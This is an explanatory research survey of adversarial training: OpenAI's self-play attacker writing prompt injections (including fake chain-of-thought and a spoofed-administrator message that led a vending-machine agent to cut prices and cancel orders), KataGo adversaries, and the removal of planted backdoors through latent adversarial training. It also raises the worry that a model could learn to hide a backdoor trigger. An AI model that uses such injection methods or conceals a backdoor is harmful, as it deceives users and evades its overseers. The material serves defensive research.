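3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens and revises them.
4. It submits one attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the threat model, it earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the task.
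6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up with a narrow range of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, an attack that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. Ensemble adversarial training also used several models, but as sources of attacks rather than targets.

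Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the attacker's learning mattered in smaller experiments. Defenders became robust faster and ended up more robust against a learning attacker than against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test its drafts. Later copies of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender. This is evidence against simple cycling, in which an attacker loses old skills as it gains new ones.

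According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6, the production model, didn't take part in this self-play. The company first finished training the attacker, then used it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. Self-play had produced a strong attacker, but it was no longer learning when GPT-5.6 trained against it.

### Was GPT-Red a good attacker?

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while the humans found them in 13%. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals.

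Being able to test drafts probably explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it sent the agent a message with fake metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

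### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

One attack GPT-Red discovered, the *fake chain-of-thought*, imitates the target's private reasoning. In one example, a web search result contained what looked like the agent's own notes about a payment instruction. GPT-5.1 copied the attacker's bank details into a document for the user, while GPT-5.6 identified the injection and ignored it.

According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's figures are about 95% and 4%. These results and the 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the attacker that had supplied its training data. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from that data, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

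Other tests differed more from the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept whole datasets, and all tasks in which an agent works on software, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

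After correcting one grading error, Wallace and colleagues found that all the human attacks from the competition failed. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust to an attacker other than GPT-Red, because people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. A more demanding test would use a new attacker with a different design and let it learn from GPT-5.6's responses.

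OpenAI reports that the training didn't affect the model's ordinary capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests. GPT-Red has been trained less on images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's results on injected text may not extend to them.

Anthropic also rewards its models for resisting injections, and Google has worked on similar methods. Google researchers helped develop ARLAS, and a 2025 paper on defending Gemini describes automated attacks on that model. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models or real incidents are too small, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

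### Repeated attack and repair in Go

Researchers found an adversary that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in 97% of games, although the same adversary loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. The attack works even though Go programs should be easier to make robust than chatbots. The best Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary skill to resist attacks.

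In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of repairing this weakness. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written examples of the ring to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training with 8% as much computation as the defence used, the adversary won 92% of games. Another adversary won 91% with a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

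The researchers then alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the retrained KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers repeated this nine times.

Each repaired program soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, as long as it could search ahead before moving. It also usually beat all earlier adversaries, so the main problem was new attacks rather than forgetting old ones. The table shows how often two adversaries beat the final program. *Visits* measure how much the program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

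| Adversary | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Last one from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New one, trained outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| New one, trained outside the nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |

Training the new adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the program. It did poorly at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection, at least when the program had time to search. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still often won against a program that searched much longer.

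Nearly all the reliable attacks were versions of the same ring, with differences that would hardly matter to a human player. The program had learned to handle the versions it had met, but not the general danger. Training against a population of past attackers would keep it from forgetting those versions, but wouldn't fix this problem, because past attackers don't use the version that comes next.

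Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's original training had helped to create the weakness. A program that only plays itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so training does little to encourage moves that would expose them. They ruled out KataGo's type of network as the explanation by training a Go program that used a transformer instead. An adversary given further training still beat it in 78% of games.

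They recommend training against many more kinds of attack, and cite population methods from other games as promising. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. OpenAI's many defenders and varied tasks address part of the diversity problem, but its results don't include the test that was so revealing in Go, which was to train a separate attacker against the finished system.

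A later, smaller experiment outside language models showed the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After adversarial training, the original attacker's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%. Successful attacks at the network's main weak point dropped by 96%, but a new attacker trained from scratch found another weak point.

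## Can training remove a flaw that the attack never triggers?

Adversarial training corrects the failures that its attack triggers, and sometimes similar ones. A flaw that appears only under a rare condition can survive because no practical search finds the condition. Attacking the model's internal state instead of its input has weakened some such flaws, most reliably when the developer knew roughly what the bad behaviour would look like.

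### How hard a rare trigger is to hit

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*. Suppose the trigger is three specific tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ possible three-token sequences, and a random 20-token prompt has 18 places where the right one could start, so the probability that the prompt contains the trigger is about $5.5 \times 10^{-13}$. The chance that at least one of a billion random prompts contains it is about 1 in 1,800. For a five-token trigger, the chance is about 1 in 2 trillion.

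A guided search does better only if a partly correct trigger changes the output at least slightly. GCG swaps one token at a time, so it gets no guidance if the model ignores incomplete triggers. The trigger may not be a fixed string either. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes how attackers have moved from rare or misspelt words to sentence structures and writing styles.

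Some triggers are too hard for any search to find. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an attacker would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehavior.

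Passing many ordinary tests isn't much reassurance. In a simple calculation by Hubinger, every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and the model then behaves well in $m$ tests. The probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ uses is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After 100,000 clean tests, this is about 50% for the next 100,000 uses and 99% for the next 10 million. The formula also assumes that the uses resemble the tests, which is false if the trigger appears only after release.

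### A classifier that should never miss an injury

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare. Given three sentences of a story, a language model generated a fourth. A classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured, even if the text only implied the injury.

The classifier first trained on 166,210 examples based on fan fiction. Three rounds of attack followed:

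1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential tokens and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the injury score.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They kept the total number of examples constant, so extra data can't explain the gains. The table gives the average time, in minutes, that a contractor needed to find one failure.

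| Attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

Training doubled the work needed to break the classifier, but a contractor could still break the final version in less than half an hour. Redwood Research, which ran the project, later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury.

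Performance on ordinary stories didn't change. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. They missed so few in large part because the threshold was strict, which also made them reject about a quarter of the harmless examples. With so few errors left, random testing could hardly show an improvement.

The stories that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of the remaining flaws had been there from the start and the earlier attacks had missed them. The contractors' attacks on the final classifier were also mostly borderline cases, such as a dead woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. When Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier themselves with the same tool but different strategies, they found more direct injuries.

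### Planted triggers

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model and then tried to train it away. Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces one. It applies more directly to poisoned training data, where an attacker also plants the flaw on purpose. For flaws that arise by themselves, it still shows that good behaviour after adversarial training doesn't prove the flaw is gone. However, those flaws could be easier or harder to remove than planted ones.

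### From inputs to internal states

Christiano proposed making the attacker's job easier. In *relaxed adversarial training*, as Hubinger presents it, the attacker only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave. For example, an attacker can write the description "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

The descriptions have to meet two conditions. If the model has a flaw, the attacker should easily find a description that exposes it. A good model should also be able to behave well under every allowed description. The second condition rules out "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because that description assumes the failure it is supposed to test for.

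The developer then has to judge how the model would behave in a situation that nobody can construct. Hubinger thought this judgment would depend heavily on tools for inspecting the model's internals.

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) suggested a more concrete version, in which the attacker changes the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute from an input. If some activation triggers bad behaviour, the attacker can set it directly, without finding an input that produces it.

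Suppose an internal unit has a value of 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the trigger is present, and the later layers produce bad behaviour whenever the value is above 4. An attack on the input leaves the unit at 0 if it doesn't find the trigger. An attacker who can change the unit directly by up to 5 can push it above 4, which raises the loss, and training can then weaken the connection between the unit and the bad behaviour. With a limit of 3, the attacker can't push the unit above 4, so training doesn't remove the flaw.

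Without any limit, the attacker would always win. It could, for instance, force the model to write any word by changing the last layer. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the attacker away from the last few layers and limiting both the number and the size of its changes. A commenter objected that if each change must be small, the attacker would have to adjust many earlier activations together to flip the switch, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total amount of change instead, so that the attacker could make a few large changes or many small ones.

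Another commenter worried that training might teach the model to hide the switch where the attacker can't find it. Jermyn agreed this could happen and thought the method had to start before a model learned to deceive.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They split the model into the layers before the attack, $f_\theta$, and the layers after it, $g_\theta$. The objective is

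$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The attack uses PGD to find the change δ to the activations that raises the loss most. The embedding attacks used against jailbreaks are a special case, in which $f_\theta$ only looks up the embeddings. In language models, the best layer to attack was usually an early one, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

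The researchers planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it on clean data while attacking either the input (the embeddings, for text) or the activations. They compared the methods by how much each improved the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and resistance to the triggers.

On ImageNet, the improvement was 68% larger with latent attacks when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% larger when it was a natural feature of the photograph. On the injury-classification data from Ziegler and colleagues, the difference was 1.0%.

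With Llama 2, which attack worked better depended on the training data. Latent attacks removed the backdoors better with one set of conversations, and embedding attacks did with another, although the triggers were the same. In some runs, training against either attack made a backdoor stronger. Training with random changes to the activations sometimes did too, so the attack isn't always the cause.

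### Aiming at a known kind of harm

The attack used by Casper and colleagues is *untargeted*, because it only pushes the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used a *targeted* attack, which looks for the change that makes a particular bad answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The model then trains to give the good answer despite this change. The attack changes activations only at the prompt's tokens, in four layers spread through the network. Each layer has its own limit on the Euclidean norm of the change.

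They tried to remove backdoors from five language models that gave harmful answers after a secret keyword. The training data consisted of ordinary prompts with pairs of harmless and harmful answers, so it included examples of the kind of harm but not the keyword. The baseline was DPO, the preference loss also used in Meta-SecAlign. The table shows a separate model's safety scores for the answers, where higher is safer.

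| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent attack | The same, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The latent attack made a large difference for all three triggers, without anyone having to find the keywords. But scores were still lower with the trigger than without it, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice", so the backdoors had probably not disappeared completely.

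Targeted attacks also require the developer to supply examples of the harmful behaviour, so training aimed at violent or abusive answers might not remove a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. An untargeted attack needs no such examples, but when Sheshadri and colleagues used one to train models against jailbreaks, it worked about as well as a targeted attack on some tests and much worse on others.

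For jailbreaks, they combined latent and embedding attacks with refusal training. The next table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with both attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

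The combined method used nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, it matched or beat R2D2, which runs GCG during training, on all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two attacks, but on Llama 2, adding the latent attack to the embedding attack improved average robustness.

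A third experiment tested whether training had erased unwanted knowledge or only suppressed it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then repeatedly retrained them on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance, and it still recovered 59.9% when the training to forget had included latent attacks.

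### A cheaper internal attack

Latent attacks avoid the search for tokens, but eight PGD steps still take about two thirds of the training computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced the cost of both the attack and the defence:

1. Score each neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks by multiplying its activation by the loss gradient, using clean training data.
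2. Remove the lowest-scoring 25% to make a smaller copy of the model.
3. Run PGD on the copy, then apply the resulting change to the full model's activations.
4. Leave the full model's weights fixed, and train only a small *low-rank* correction, which can change the activations in just a few directions.

They tested the method on classifiers, with attacks that add a suffix to the text. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B classifying film reviews.

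| Training | GCG success rate | Trillions of operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750 |
| Embedding attack | 8% | 185 |
| Latent attack, all weights trained | 2% | 167 |
| Low-rank, circuit-guided | 15% | 140 |

Across three models, the method used an average of 29.6% less computation than ordinary latent training, but the resulting models were always less robust. In a test on a smaller model, the choice of neurons mattered a lot. Removing the lowest-scoring 25% raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, while removing a random 25% raised it to 95%.

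He and colleagues didn't test planted triggers, and their shortcut may work poorly on them. A neuron that is active only when a trigger is present has zero activation on clean data, so its score is also zero. It would be among the first neurons removed, and the attack on the smaller copy could then never use it.

### What internal attacks cost

An internal attack can create states that no input produces. Suppose the activations of two units always add up to 1, because both depend on the same feature of the input. If both are at 0.5, an attacker who can change each by 0.5 can raise both to 1. Training then has to make the model behave well in a situation that never occurs, which may use up capacity or blur a useful distinction. Casper and colleagues kept the changed activations within the range that ordinary inputs produce, but values that are each normal can still form an impossible combination.

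The measured losses were modest. One of the larger ones was a 2.5-point drop on the MMLU knowledge test in the jailbreak experiment, and that model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. In the backdoor experiment, adding the latent attack lowered the MMLU score by less than a point compared with DPO alone. Casper and colleagues found that latent attacks usually harmed ordinary performance less than input attacks did.

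Choosing the settings is harder for activations than for images. A developer can look at an image changed by ε = 8 and see whether the change is small, but can't judge a distance between activations this way. Both teams found that results depended strongly on the layer and the size of the change. The researchers could measure success because they knew the triggers, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a particular setting has removed the backdoor or strengthened it.

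One alternative is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways, so removing the known one may also suppress the unknown one. In the 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When the researchers planted up to four backdoors together, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others.
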